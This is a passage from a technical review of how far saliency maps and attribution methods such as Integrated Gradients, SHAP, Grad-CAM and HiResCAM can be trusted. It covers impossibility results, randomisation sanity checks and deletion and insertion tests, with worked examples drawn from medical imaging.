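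An image has thousands of pixels, and completeness fixes only the sum of their attributions. If a model is a sum of functions of one pixel each, then by linearity Integrated Gradients and SHAP attribute to each pixel the change in its own function between the baseline and the input. Changing the function's values only between those two points, as in $g$, doesn't alter any attribution.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a limit that holds for any complete and linear method and any rule that turns its attributions into a yes or a no. In the worst case, the rule's rate of correct yeses and its rate of correct noes add up to at most 1. The proof assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input does not determine its behaviour elsewhere, which is easily true of neural networks. It also assumes that the question is about a neighbourhood of the input,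 and that the model can change between that neighbourhood and the baseline. The theorem covers questions that people often use heatmaps to answer, such as whether a model depends on a spurious feature, or in which direction a feature would have to change to improve the outcome.

A worst case may never arise in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They compared inferences from attributions with how the networks behaved when the inputs changed, and drew ROC curves, which plot the rate of correct alarms against the rate of false alarms at every threshold. The curves for Integrated Gradients and SHAP often lay close to the diagonal that random guessing would produce, so the problem is not limited to contrived networks.

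The theorem does not apply in several cases. In a linear model, the Integrated Gradients value of pixel $i$ is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, so dividing by the difference from the baseline recovers the weight, which predicts the effect of any change. If a gradient exists and is not zero, it gives the right direction for a small enough step, but it does not indicate how small the step must be. Completeness also gives the exact change in output when the whole image is replaced by the baseline, but medical figures are seldom used to answer that question. For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and evaluating the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which needs no attribution method.

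Raw gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and occlusion are not complete in general, so the theorem does not apply to them. This does not show that they are reliable. Günther and colleagues use a different argument that covers raw gradients, and they extend many of their negative results to methods that start from the gradient. They also show that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative when the depth is limited. In both papers, an explanation supports conclusions about a model's behaviour only if the model is known to be simple, but people mostly want explanations for complex models.

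*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a further limit, which matters when comparing maps from two models rather than from two images. When two features carry nearly the same information, as neighbouring pixels of an X-ray do, two equally accurate models can rely on different ones. A ranking of these features must then either change from one model to the other or be wrong about at least one model, unless it leaves the two features unranked. So when a new version of a network produces a map with a slightly different focus, the difference may reflect an arbitrary choice between interchangeable pixels, with no gain or loss in what the network has learned.

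### Different gradients for the same probabilities

The guarantees so far apply to the function that the software differentiates, which for most methods is the class score. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that in many networks the gradient of this score can take any form without affecting any prediction.

A network that chooses between several classes usually turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

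$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Adding the same number to every score multiplies the top and the bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. The number can even be different for every image. If $g(x)$ is any function of the image, a network with the scores $S_c(x) + g(x)$ makes exactly the same predictions as the original, but its gradients are

$$\nabla\big(S_c + g\big) = \nabla S_c + \nabla g$$

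A network with a score of 3 for pneumonia and 1 for tuberculosis gives pneumonia a probability of 0.88. Let $g$, which is added to both scores, be ten times the brightness of one pixel in the corner of the film. If that pixel has a brightness of 0.5, the scores become 8 and 6, and the probability is still 0.88. But the value at that pixel in the gradient map for pneumonia rises by 10, and the corner may now be the brightest spot in the map. A reader would suspect that the network relies on something in the corner, although the corner has no more influence on the diagnosis than before.

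This example exposes a gap in implementation invariance, another of Sundararajan and colleagues' axioms. The axiom requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. Gradients satisfy it only if "output" means the score. The two networks in this example have different maps even though no doctor could tell the networks apart.

Networks with a single disease output and an ordinary sigmoid don't have this problem, because the probability determines the score, $S = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. For networks with several competing classes, taking the gradient of the probability or of the difference between two scores avoids the problem, since $g$ cancels out of both. The result then also depends on the other classes, which is why Simonyan and colleagues preferred scores. Srinivas and Fleuret similarly advise that tests that delete pixels measure the change in probability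 or accuracy, not just in the score.

Gradient maps of ordinary networks, to which nobody has deliberately added a hidden function, tend to look meaningful even though the predictions do not require it. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that a classifier's scores also work as a rough model of what images of each class look like, and that the gradients reflect this model. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Training that brought the model closer to the real images made the gradients more structured and more useful as explanations, and training that moved it further away had the opposite effect. The classifier with the better maps was less accurate, labelling 72.2 per cent of test images correctly instead of 78.0.

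If the hypothesis is right, a good-looking gradient map may show features typical of a class rather than features that distinguish it from other classes. A shadow in the lung that raises the scores for pneumonia and tuberculosis equally would appear on the maps for both diseases but would not affect the choice between them.

### How Grad-CAM loses the location of the evidence

Grad-CAM has a problem of its own, and it comes from the averaging step. Consider a network whose last convolutional layer has one feature map with just two positions, left and right. The activation is 2 at both. The final layer multiplies the left activation by 3 and the right one by −1 and adds the results:

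$$S = 3 \times 2 + (-1) \times 2 = 4$$

The left side of the image raises the score by 6 and the right side lowers it by 2. The gradients of the score with respect to the activations are the weights, 3 and −1. Grad-CAM averages them to get 1 and multiplies the feature map by that average, so its map is (2, 2). Both sides have the same colour, although the right side is evidence against the diagnosis.

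Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose leaving out the average. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the feature maps:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k\Big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication position by position. In the example, this gives (6, −2) before the final ReLU and (6, 0) after it. The two values before the ReLU add up to the score of 4.

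The difference matters when comparing maps from before and after a change to the image. Suppose someone erases whatever caused the activation on the left, leaving activations of (0, 2). The score falls from 4 to −2, and the network no longer reports the disease. The Grad-CAM map becomes (0, 2), with the right side in full colour, so a reader would think the network has shifted to new evidence there. HiResCAM gives (0, −2), which is blank after the ReLU. This is correct because nothing in the image supports the diagnosis any more.

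Averaging can also hide evidence. If the weights are 3 on the left and −5 on the right, their average is −1, which makes the Grad-CAM map negative everywhere. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so the map is blank even though the left side adds 6 to the score.

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM highlights exactly the locations that raise the class score, under two conditions. The network must end in a single fully connected layer, which takes one weighted sum of all the activations, and the map must be computed at the last convolutional layer. The score is then the sum of the map's values before the ReLU, plus a constant. Because the final layer is linear, the guarantee also covers large changes. Setting the left activation in the example to zero lowers the score by exactly 6.

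Many common networks, including standard ResNets and DenseNets, average each feature map before the final layer. Every position in a map then has the same weight, so Grad-CAM's averaging changes nothing and the two methods produce identical heatmaps. For networks that end in several fully connected layers, such as the older VGG networks, neither method has a guarantee. A caption that names only the heatmap method is therefore incomplete, because the same method can be exact for one network and misleading for another.

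Draelos and Carin measured how far Grad-CAM departs from the network's calculation. They modified a ResNet and a DenseNet so that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM would differ, then compared the maps for 20 kinds of object in ordinary photographs. Grad-CAM deviated from the true contributions for every kind of object. HiResCAM's deviation was zero, but they computed the true contributions with the same formula as HiResCAM, so this result follows from the proof and does not independently test it.

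In a survey in the same paper, Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps, one from Grad-CAM and one from HiResCAM, without naming the methods, and collected 3,750 answers. For most kinds of object, the workers found the Grad-CAM maps larger, rounder and more focused on the object. For sofas, 80 per cent of the answers rated the Grad-CAM map as more focused and 13 per cent the HiResCAM map. Grad-CAM is the less faithful method, but its maps looked more plausible, so an author who chooses between the two by looking at the results would probably choose Grad-CAM.

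Draelos and Carin also show chest CT scans with two lung findings. The HiResCAM maps lie over the lungs, while the Grad-CAM maps for the same network and scans lie over the heart and the body wall. A reader of the Grad-CAM maps would conclude that the network had learned something absurd. These selected examples show that an alarming map can result from the method, but they do not indicate how often this happens. The collarbone in the smartphone figure could be another case, depending on that network's final layers.

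### Maps of regions that the network cannot use

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built an extreme case, a network whose output cannot depend on part of the image. They started from a VGG network, whose last feature maps measure 14 × 14, and permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the lower nine rows of those maps to the rest of the network. The remaining rows still depend on some pixels further down the image because filters overlap, but the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24 per cent of the image, cannot affect the output. The network still classified photographs reasonably well, with the right class out of 1,000 for 66.5 per cent of them, compared with 71.5 per cent for the same network without this restriction.

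Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made 200 test images that each contain two animals of the same species, one in the upper part and one below it, in the region without influence. Half are composites of two photographs, and half come from an image generator. A faithful map would leave the lower animal blank. To measure how much of a map lies in the region without influence, they divided the norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of the map's values there by the norm of the whole map and multiplied by 100.

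| Method | Composite photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A map with the same value everywhere would score $100\sqrt{54/224} \approx 49$. Grad-CAM scores well below that, so its maps favour the part of the image the network uses. Its scores are still far from zero and vary a lot from image to image, with a standard deviation of 13.4 on the composites. Eigen-CAM, which takes its weights from the main pattern of variation in the feature maps and ignores the class, did slightly worse than a uniform map.

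Averaging is again the cause. If the weights in the two-position example are 3 and 0, the right side has no influence on the score. Grad-CAM averages the weights to 1.5 and produces the map (3, 3), so the right side is as red as the left. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a version of this effect for a small network with random weights that has no access to the lower half of the image. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image is not completely black, and their lower bound on it increases with the brightness of the spot. The theorem covers only untrained networks with one final layer, but the same effect appears in the experiment with a trained network.

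If someone now erases the lower animal, the network's output stays exactly the same, because those pixels cannot affect it. The Grad-CAM map still loses much of its lower patch, because the animal caused the activations that produced the patch. So when an author erases an opacity and the red patch over it disappears, the disappearance alone is not evidence that the network relied on the opacity. A fall in the predicted probability is evidence that something about the edit mattered, but that evidence does not depend on the map.

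HiResCAM passes this test but has a different flaw. Its map was blank over the lower 61 per cent of the image, although only the lower 24 per cent has no influence on the output. The pixels in between can still affect the output through the overlapping filters. HiResCAM's guarantee applies to positions in the last feature map, each of which depends on an area of the image larger than the square that the software colours in. A zero at one of these positions means that the network did not use the activation there, but editing the pixels underneath could still change the score.

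### What scaling does to a pair

Even a perfect formula is of little use if the display removes the relevant information. The usual rescaling of each map to a fixed range can do this to a before-and-after pair. Suppose that the map of an X-ray has the raw values (0.8, 0.4, 0) at three positions, and that after an edit they are (0.02, 0.01, 0). The values have fallen to a fortieth. Dividing each map by its own maximum gives

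$$\frac{(0.8,\ 0.4,\ 0)}{0.8} = (1,\ 0.5,\ 0), \qquad \frac{(0.02,\ 0.01,\ 0)}{0.02} = (1,\ 0.5,\ 0)$$

and the two pictures are identical. A reader would conclude that the edit made no difference to the network. Unless a map is completely blank, scaling to its own maximum always produces at least one spot in the strongest colour, so a finding that the network has all but ruled out can look as prominent as one it is certain of.

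Some software also subtracts the smallest value before it divides:

$$M'_i = \frac{M_i - \min M}{\max M - \min M}$$

*Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) reports that this min-max scaling is the most common choice in research that uses class activation maps to locate objects. It also reports that the range of raw values varies considerably between images, and that some maps have an exceptionally low minimum, which raises the scaled values across almost the entire map. For example, if the raw values are (0.8, 0.4, 0), the middle one is scaled to 0.5. If the last value is −2 instead of 0, the middle one is scaled to 0.86, although its raw value is still 0.4. An edit that creates one strongly negative spot can therefore turn the rest of the map red.

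*Visual-TCAV* (2024), which maps where a network detects a given concept, tested how scaling affects the maps for images that lack the concept. For each of several artificial tags, it compared 200 images containing the tag with 200 images of the same classes without it. Scaling each map to its own minimum and maximum worked fairly well on the tagged images, but it substantially raised the values on the untagged ones, where the maps should have been nearly empty. The paper instead scales the maps for each concept to common limits, estimated from examples with and without the concept.

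A common scale is easy to apply to a before-and-after pair. On the first map's scale, the edited X-ray's map would have the values (0.025, 0.0125, 0) and would correctly look almost blank. *Visualization for Multivariate Gaussian Anomaly Detection in Images* (2023) distinguishes between separate colour scales, which bring out the detail within each type of map, and a single maximum for all of them, which makes their magnitudes comparable. The single maximum is set at the 99th percentile of the values in the dataset. A figure used as evidence of a difference between two maps needs the single maximum, or at least a colour bar with the raw values beside each map.

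However, showing two saliency maps on the same scale does not by itself make them comparable. The gradient of a sigmoid probability contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.082 at a probability of 0.91 and 0.001 at 0.999. If an edit raised the predicted probability of pneumonia from 0.91 to 0.999 without changing the gradient of the score, the map of the probability would become about 80 times fainter on that scale.

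## Tests that randomise the model or its training labels

The formula for a saliency map does not show how much of the map comes from what the network learned and how much from the image. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests to find out. Both keep the image the same and change the network, either by replacing its weights with random numbers or by training it on shuffled labels. If a map looks the same for a trained network and an untrained one, it contains no information about what the network learned, so nobody can use it to check whether the network learned the right thing.

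### Replacing the learned weights

In cascading randomisation, Adebayo and colleagues replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and recompute the map. They then do the same for the layer below, and continue until no trained weights remain. This takes 17 steps for the photograph classifier Inception v3. In layer-by-layer randomisation, they randomise a single layer and leave all the others as trained, to see how much the map depends on that layer.

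Adebayo and colleagues compared each new map with the original by eye and with several measures of similarity. The Spearman rank correlation compares how two maps order the pixels from least to most important. It is 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the maps are unrelated. They computed it on the signed attributions and on their absolute values. For photographs they also used SSIM, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures patch by patch and equals 1 for identical pictures.

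The gradient maps changed, and so did the Grad-CAM maps. Guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same, however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised and whichever single layer they chose. So did the maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. One example is medical. For a network trained to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for the same network with completely random weights. (Arun and colleagues later ran the weight test on chest X-ray models.)

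Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird was still recognisable after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights, and the rank correlation of absolute values with the original maps remained high. But the signs were scrambled, so the correlation with signs included fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

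### Training on shuffled labels

For the other test, Adebayo and colleagues randomly reassigned the labels of small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, then trained networks until they gave the assigned label for more than 95 per cent of the training images. Because the new labels were unrelated to the pictures, the networks could only memorise them, and they did no better than guessing on new images. Adebayo and colleagues then compared these networks' saliency maps with those of networks trained on the true labels, using the same test images.

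To apply the label test to CT scans, one could shuffle the diagnoses among the scans and train a new network on the shuffled data. If the new network's saliency maps looked like the original network's, the maps would explain nothing about the relationship between a scan and its diagnosis.

Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly in this test but still gave positive attributions to most of the digit. In the Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps, many attributions changed sign, but the digit stayed clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations, although the network had only memorised arbitrary labels.

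### Outlines without learning

The maps that changed least look much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared this output with saliency maps for Inception v3 and found a striking resemblance, especially for guided backpropagation. The edges in a photograph tend to lie on the object that the network classifies, so a viewer who expects the map to highlight that object will see the match as confirmation.

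Even a network with random weights can produce edges. Adebayo and colleagues derive this for a network with one small filter, a ReLU, and a sum over all positions. A version for a single row of pixels, with an arbitrary filter, is

$$S = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}\big(2x_{i-1} - x_i - 0.8\,x_{i+1}\big)$$

Suppose the pixels on the left have brightness 1 and those on the right 2. Away from the boundary, every ReLU is on, and the gradient is 2 − 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 on both sides. The two ReLUs at the boundary are off, so some terms drop out of the sum for the pixels around them. The gradients at the four pixels nearest the boundary are −1.8, −0.8, 2 and 1, so the map marks the boundary even though the filter is untrained.

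Methods that multiply by the input also preserve outlines, because they cannot colour black pixels, so in an image of a digit on a black background only the digit can have colour. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers instead of gradients and found that the structure of the image still dominated the result. A hand X-ray also has a black background, so gradient times input will produce a hand-shaped map whatever the network computes.

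Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied to an earlier version of this work in *A Note about*. They point out that nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical digit image are black. With a black baseline, these pixels get an attribution of 0 from every network, and the shared zeros push the rank correlation of absolute values towards 1. When they left these pixels out, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomised, roughly the same as for two maps made by multiplying the image by random numbers (0.42). With signs included, the correlation after randomisation fell to 0.

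Sundararajan and Taly conclude that the experiments do not show Integrated Gradients to be insensitive to the network's weights, but they add that they have not shown the method to be trustworthy either. They blame the way the maps were displayed rather than the formula. The attributions did change, but taking absolute values hid the change. The sum of the attributions also approached 0 as the weights became random, but rescaling the maps to full range hid this.

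### A verdict that depends on the task

A picture of one digit on a black background has nothing to highlight except the digit. A correct map for a trained network may therefore look like a meaningless map for an untrained one, so their similarity is weak evidence about the method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, call this confounding because the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses. They suspect a similar effect in ImageNet, where many photographs show a single, centred object.

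They designed tasks for which the correct map is known and should differ from that of an untrained network:

- A network had to recognise whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. For complete digits, its guided backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network.
- Some digit images also contained a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, both with 99 per cent accuracy. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the digit for one network and the shape for the other.
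- Each image consisted of two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. After training to about 77 per cent accuracy, the maps from both methods highlighted only the relevant photograph. For a network with random weights, they highlighted both.

Guided backpropagation passes in all these cases, so its maps can depend on what a network has learned. However, the evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, and it does not overturn the earlier failures, such as the two indistinguishable maps of the hand X-ray. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that if both methods pass once the task is suitable, the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

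The results of these tests may not carry over from one kind of image to another. A hand on a black background resembles a digit image, while a chest X-ray contains ribs, a heart, lungs and often tubes. Anyone who relies on these tests should therefore run them on the network and images they are studying.

### Noise gets the best score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem in how the tests measure similarity. For two patches $A$ and $B$ at the same place in two maps, SSIM is the product of two factors. One compares their average values, and the other is

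$$s = \frac{C + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B)}{C + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)}$$

where cov is the covariance of the two patches, var the variance of each, and $C$ a small constant. In a randomisation test, a low SSIM counts as a good result, because it means that the map has changed.

If the averages and variances are fixed and the covariance is not negative, the absolute value of SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. For example, if both variances are 0.04 and $C$ is 0.0009, a covariance of 0.03 gives $s = 0.75$ and a covariance of 0 gives $s = 0.01$. Random noise generated separately for each network has an expected covariance of zero, so it gets the best possible score even though it explains nothing about the network. Binder and colleagues prove the same for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference.

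Noise in the maps also distorts comparisons between real methods. Gradient maps of deep networks are speckled, which lowers their similarity scores whether or not the underlying information has changed. Binder and colleagues compared methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by blurring the regions that each map rated highest and recording how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation did much better than plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, although it does worse than all three in the weight test. Blurring has the drawback of producing unnatural images, but such a large disagreement makes it hard to treat the weight test as a ranking. Binder and colleagues recommend using it only to check whether randomisation changes the map.

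Similarity measures can have the opposite problem with smooth maps and overstate how alike they are. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception v3, the SSIM values for Grad-CAM were as high as those for guided backpropagation, so both methods would have failed the test if judged by SSIM alone. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that, after a transformer for medical images was fully randomised, its built-in map still had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original. But the rank correlation was negative, and the top tenths of the two maps overlapped by 11 per cent, about what chance would give. Two smooth maps without negative values can have a high cosine similarity even if they highlight different places.

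There is also no agreed threshold above which two maps count as the same. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (Sriram and Conati, 2023) proposes an SSIM of 0.99, based on a scale that links SSIM to how similar people find two pictures. This is very lenient, because a map with an SSIM of 0.98 after randomisation would count as changed even though the scale rates that similarity as "good". Sriram and Conati intend the threshold as a minimum and suggest a stricter one for applications that need it.

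### What randomisation leaves intact

Binder and colleagues also object that a faithful map should not change completely during cascading randomisation. The process starts at the output, so the lower layers keep their trained weights until late. If those layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it, whatever its weights, so the lake should be blank in the maps made before and after randomising the later layers.

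Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives equal numbers of strong and weak activations, and every strong one is at least ten times as large as any weak one. Binder and colleagues proved that the chance that the weak activations together outweigh a positive contribution from the strong ones is then at most about 3 per cent.

Randomising a single layer may change even less. Many networks have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unaltered. Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, which has skip connections, and found that the class scores before and after were still strongly correlated. Maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the score back through the network one layer at a time, barely changed. This was the correct result, because the network was still computing much the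 same thing.

This objection helps interpret a recent cascading test. *FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on detecting crop diseases, gives the average rank correlation between original and new maps for 40 images of apple plants.

| Parts with random weights | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| and block 18 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| and blocks 14 to 17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| and blocks 10 to 13 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
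| and blocks 6 to 9 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails and that low-level image structure determines much of its map. However, the image structure was the same in every row, so if it were the main cause, the correlation should have stayed high to the end, but it fell to 0.32 once blocks 14 to 17 were random. The SmoothGrad maps seem to depend on learned weights, though mostly on those in the middle of the network, so they are poor evidence about how the final classifier uses what the middle layers detect.

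*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG16, which turn image features into class scores, and left the lower layers trained. SplitLRP's maps from before and after had a rank correlation of about 1.00. The trained lower layers can explain some resemblance between the maps, but hardly a perfect match. Since randomising the layers made the class scores arbitrary, a map that stayed the same cannot explain why the trained network preferred one class to another.

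### Passes, failures and changes in the input

Sarpong and Commey call the two tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative. A pass means only that the learned weights or the training labels have some effect on the map, not that it highlights the right places. Grad-CAM passed with Inception v3, yet Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that it highlights regions a network cannot use. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) compared 11 networks and reported that pretraining made maps depend more on learned weights but did not consistently bring them closer to the regions that people had outlined.

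If a method fails, its maps are unsuitable for judging what the randomised part of that network learned. The verdict applies only to the network, images, display and similarity measure in the test, and the method may do better with others. Researchers can also reach different verdicts from the same experiment. Sarpong and Commey list Integrated Gradients and gradient times input as passing, based on results that Adebayo and colleagues left undecided. A pass is reasonable for the signed numbers but not for the pictures, because the bird was still visible in them.

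*Playing the network backward* (2026) proves that randomising a network's weights can greatly change the paths a calculation takes back through the network, and finds that the resulting map may still look similar. It adds that the calculation's sensitivity to the weights does not make such a map adequate for debugging, since the user sees only the map.

Both tests change the model and keep the input fixed, so a method can pass them and still be useless for a before-and-after pair, where usually only the input changes. For example, the gradient map of a linear model passes because it changes with the weights, but it stays the same when someone erases an opacity from an X-ray.

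An edge detector fails both randomisation tests because it ignores the network, but it reacts to almost any visible edit. If someone erases a sharply outlined opacity, the outline disappears from the edge map, whether the predicted probability of pneumonia falls from 0.91 to 0.15 or stays the same. When a saliency method fails the tests in the same way, a difference between its maps from before and after an edit may show only that the image has changed.

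## Tests that remove or restore the highlighted regions

Removal tests change the image and keep the trained network the same, so they resemble a before-and-after pair more closely than randomisation tests do. The tester removes the parts of the image that a saliency map rates highest and records how the network's output changes. If the map correctly shows what the output depends on, the output should fall quickly.

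### Deletion and insertion

The two standard versions are deletion and insertion, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko popularised in 2018. Deletion works as follows:

1. Divide the image into patches, or take single pixels, and rank them by their values on the map.
2. Replace the top-ranked patch with a filling, such as black, and record the network's probability for the class.
3. Do the same with the next patch, and continue until nothing of the image is left.
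4. Plot the probability against the share of the image removed, and compute the area under the curve.

A low area under the deletion curve is good because it means the probability fell early. Insertion starts with an empty or heavily blurred image and restores the patches in the same order, so a high area is good. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) adapts both tests to networks that locate objects, by tracking how similar the output stays to the original detection.

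Suppose that an X-ray consists of only four patches and that a map ranks them A, B, C, D. The pneumonia network gives these probabilities:

| Patches removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Insertion | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Each step covers a quarter of the image. If straight lines join the points, the area under the deletion curve is

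$$0.25 \times \left(\tfrac{0.90}{2} + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.10 + \tfrac{0.10}{2}\right) = 0.325$$

and the area under the insertion curve is 0.70. A map with the opposite ranking would remove D first, then C, then B. This produces the same images as the insertion test in reverse, so that map's deletion score would be 0.70, much worse than 0.325.

These tests measure how the network responds when regions are removed or restored. Those responses could be studied without a map, but the tests use them only to score the map's ranking of the regions. The map's values affect the score only through that ranking. A map with the values 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 gets the same score as one that gives the same regions 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.87, although the second would look red all over. Rescaling a map for display therefore doesn't change its score, but a good score doesn't mean that the colours are in proportion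 to the regions' effects on the network's response.

The score also depends on where the curve starts. A network that gives an X-ray a probability of 0.60 tends to have a smaller deletion area than one that gives it 0.90, even if its map is no better. *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection* corrects for this by subtracting the deletion area from the original probability, which gives 0.90 − 0.325 = 0.575 in the example. For insertion, it subtracts the probability for the blurred image from the insertion area. It removes pixels in twenty steps and fills the gaps with the average colour of the retina, while other papers use black, white or noise.

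### When the filling itself changes the output

A classifier has usually never seen an X-ray with black squares in it, so its probability may fall because the image is unfamiliar, whether or not the missing patches contained any evidence. In the example, suppose the probability drops to 0.15 when any one patch is blacked out, and to 0.10 after the second. Every map, even one with a random ranking, then gets a deletion score of 0.21, which is better than the 0.325 of the good map above.

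*AttributionLab* (2023) tested this problem on networks designed so that the important pixels are known. It ranked attribution methods by removal tests and compared that ranking with one based on the known pixels. The two rankings agreed substantially less when the removed pixels were filled with values the network was not trained on. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, report deletion and insertion scores for brain MRI but treat them with caution because the tests "construct inputs the model has never seen".

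An unnatural-looking image can also keep the network's probability high. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. Their standard network's Grad-CAM maps had an excellent insertion score (0.96) but a poor deletion score (0.69) for meningioma, and a poor insertion score (0.43) but an excellent deletion score (0.07) for pituitary tumours.

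A simple explanation for these results is that the network tends to predict meningioma whenever most of the image is missing. That would raise both meningioma curves and lower both pituitary curves, whatever the maps look like. It is hard to see why the same method would otherwise do well on one test for one tumour and on the other test for another. Akter and colleagues do not report the network's output for an empty image, which would settle the question.

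They mainly wanted to compare this network with a second one, whose training encouraged the Grad-CAM map to move with the image when the image is flipped or cropped. The second network's maps overlapped more with the tumours. It had a better average insertion score (0.78 against 0.73) but a worse deletion score (0.41 against 0.36). A third test, IROF, which removes whole regions of similar pixels, gave both networks 0.57. Someone who reported only insertion or only deletion could therefore have chosen which network appeared to have the more faithful maps. Neither conclusion would have been safe, because the differences are about as large as the variation between the five splits of the data.

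The filling and the order of removal also affect how reliable the scores are. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) measured the reliability of four versions of IROF on satellite images. Removing the most relevant regions first gave a reliability of 0.61 with black filling and 0.64 with the average value. Removing the least relevant regions first, also with the average value, gave 0.75. Removing the most relevant regions first is less reliable partly because an image may contain the same evidence several times. If a patient has pneumonia in both lungs, erasing the opacity in the left lung may barely lower the predicted probability of pneumonia, although the network uses the opacities in both lungs.

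### Retraining, better fillings and masking

In 2019, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced an early remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". ROAR removes the top-ranked pixels from all training and test images, trains a new network on what is left, and measures how much accuracy drops. Because the new network is trained on images with gaps, a drop in accuracy is more likely to reflect missing evidence than unfamiliarity with the gaps. Several attribution methods did hardly better than a random ranking.

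ROAR takes a lot of computation because each method needs a new network for every share of pixels removed, so testing seven methods at five levels means training 35 networks. A more basic problem is that ROAR tests these new networks instead of the one the map was meant to explain. If the opacities are missing, a new network may learn to use the shape of the heart, and its accuracy is then little evidence of what the original network relied on. The gaps can also reveal the diagnosis, since a hole in the shape of an opacity is itself a sign of pneumonia.

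ROAD, which Rong, Leemann and colleagues published in 2022, avoids retraining. It estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise, so the result differs less from the network's training images than a black square would. Researchers still use it, and *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports ROAD results alongside those from ordinary deletion. But in a medical image, the neighbouring pixels may also show the disease. If the test removes the middle of a large opacity, estimating the missing pixels from those around them will restore it.

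An image generator can fill the removed region more realistically. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses a version of Stable Diffusion that fills in missing parts of pictures. The score then also depends on the generator, and one trained on few chest images may add a lesion or an anatomically impossible rib.

Filling a removed region with real tissue from an image of the opposite class avoids having to invent image content. The review *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) describes a swap test for brain scans, which exchanges patches with a reference scan chosen according to the network's prediction. This works because software has aligned the scans, so each part of the brain lies in roughly the same place in both. Chest X-rays are harder to match because patients differ in size and posture, and a transplanted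 patch can leave visible seams.

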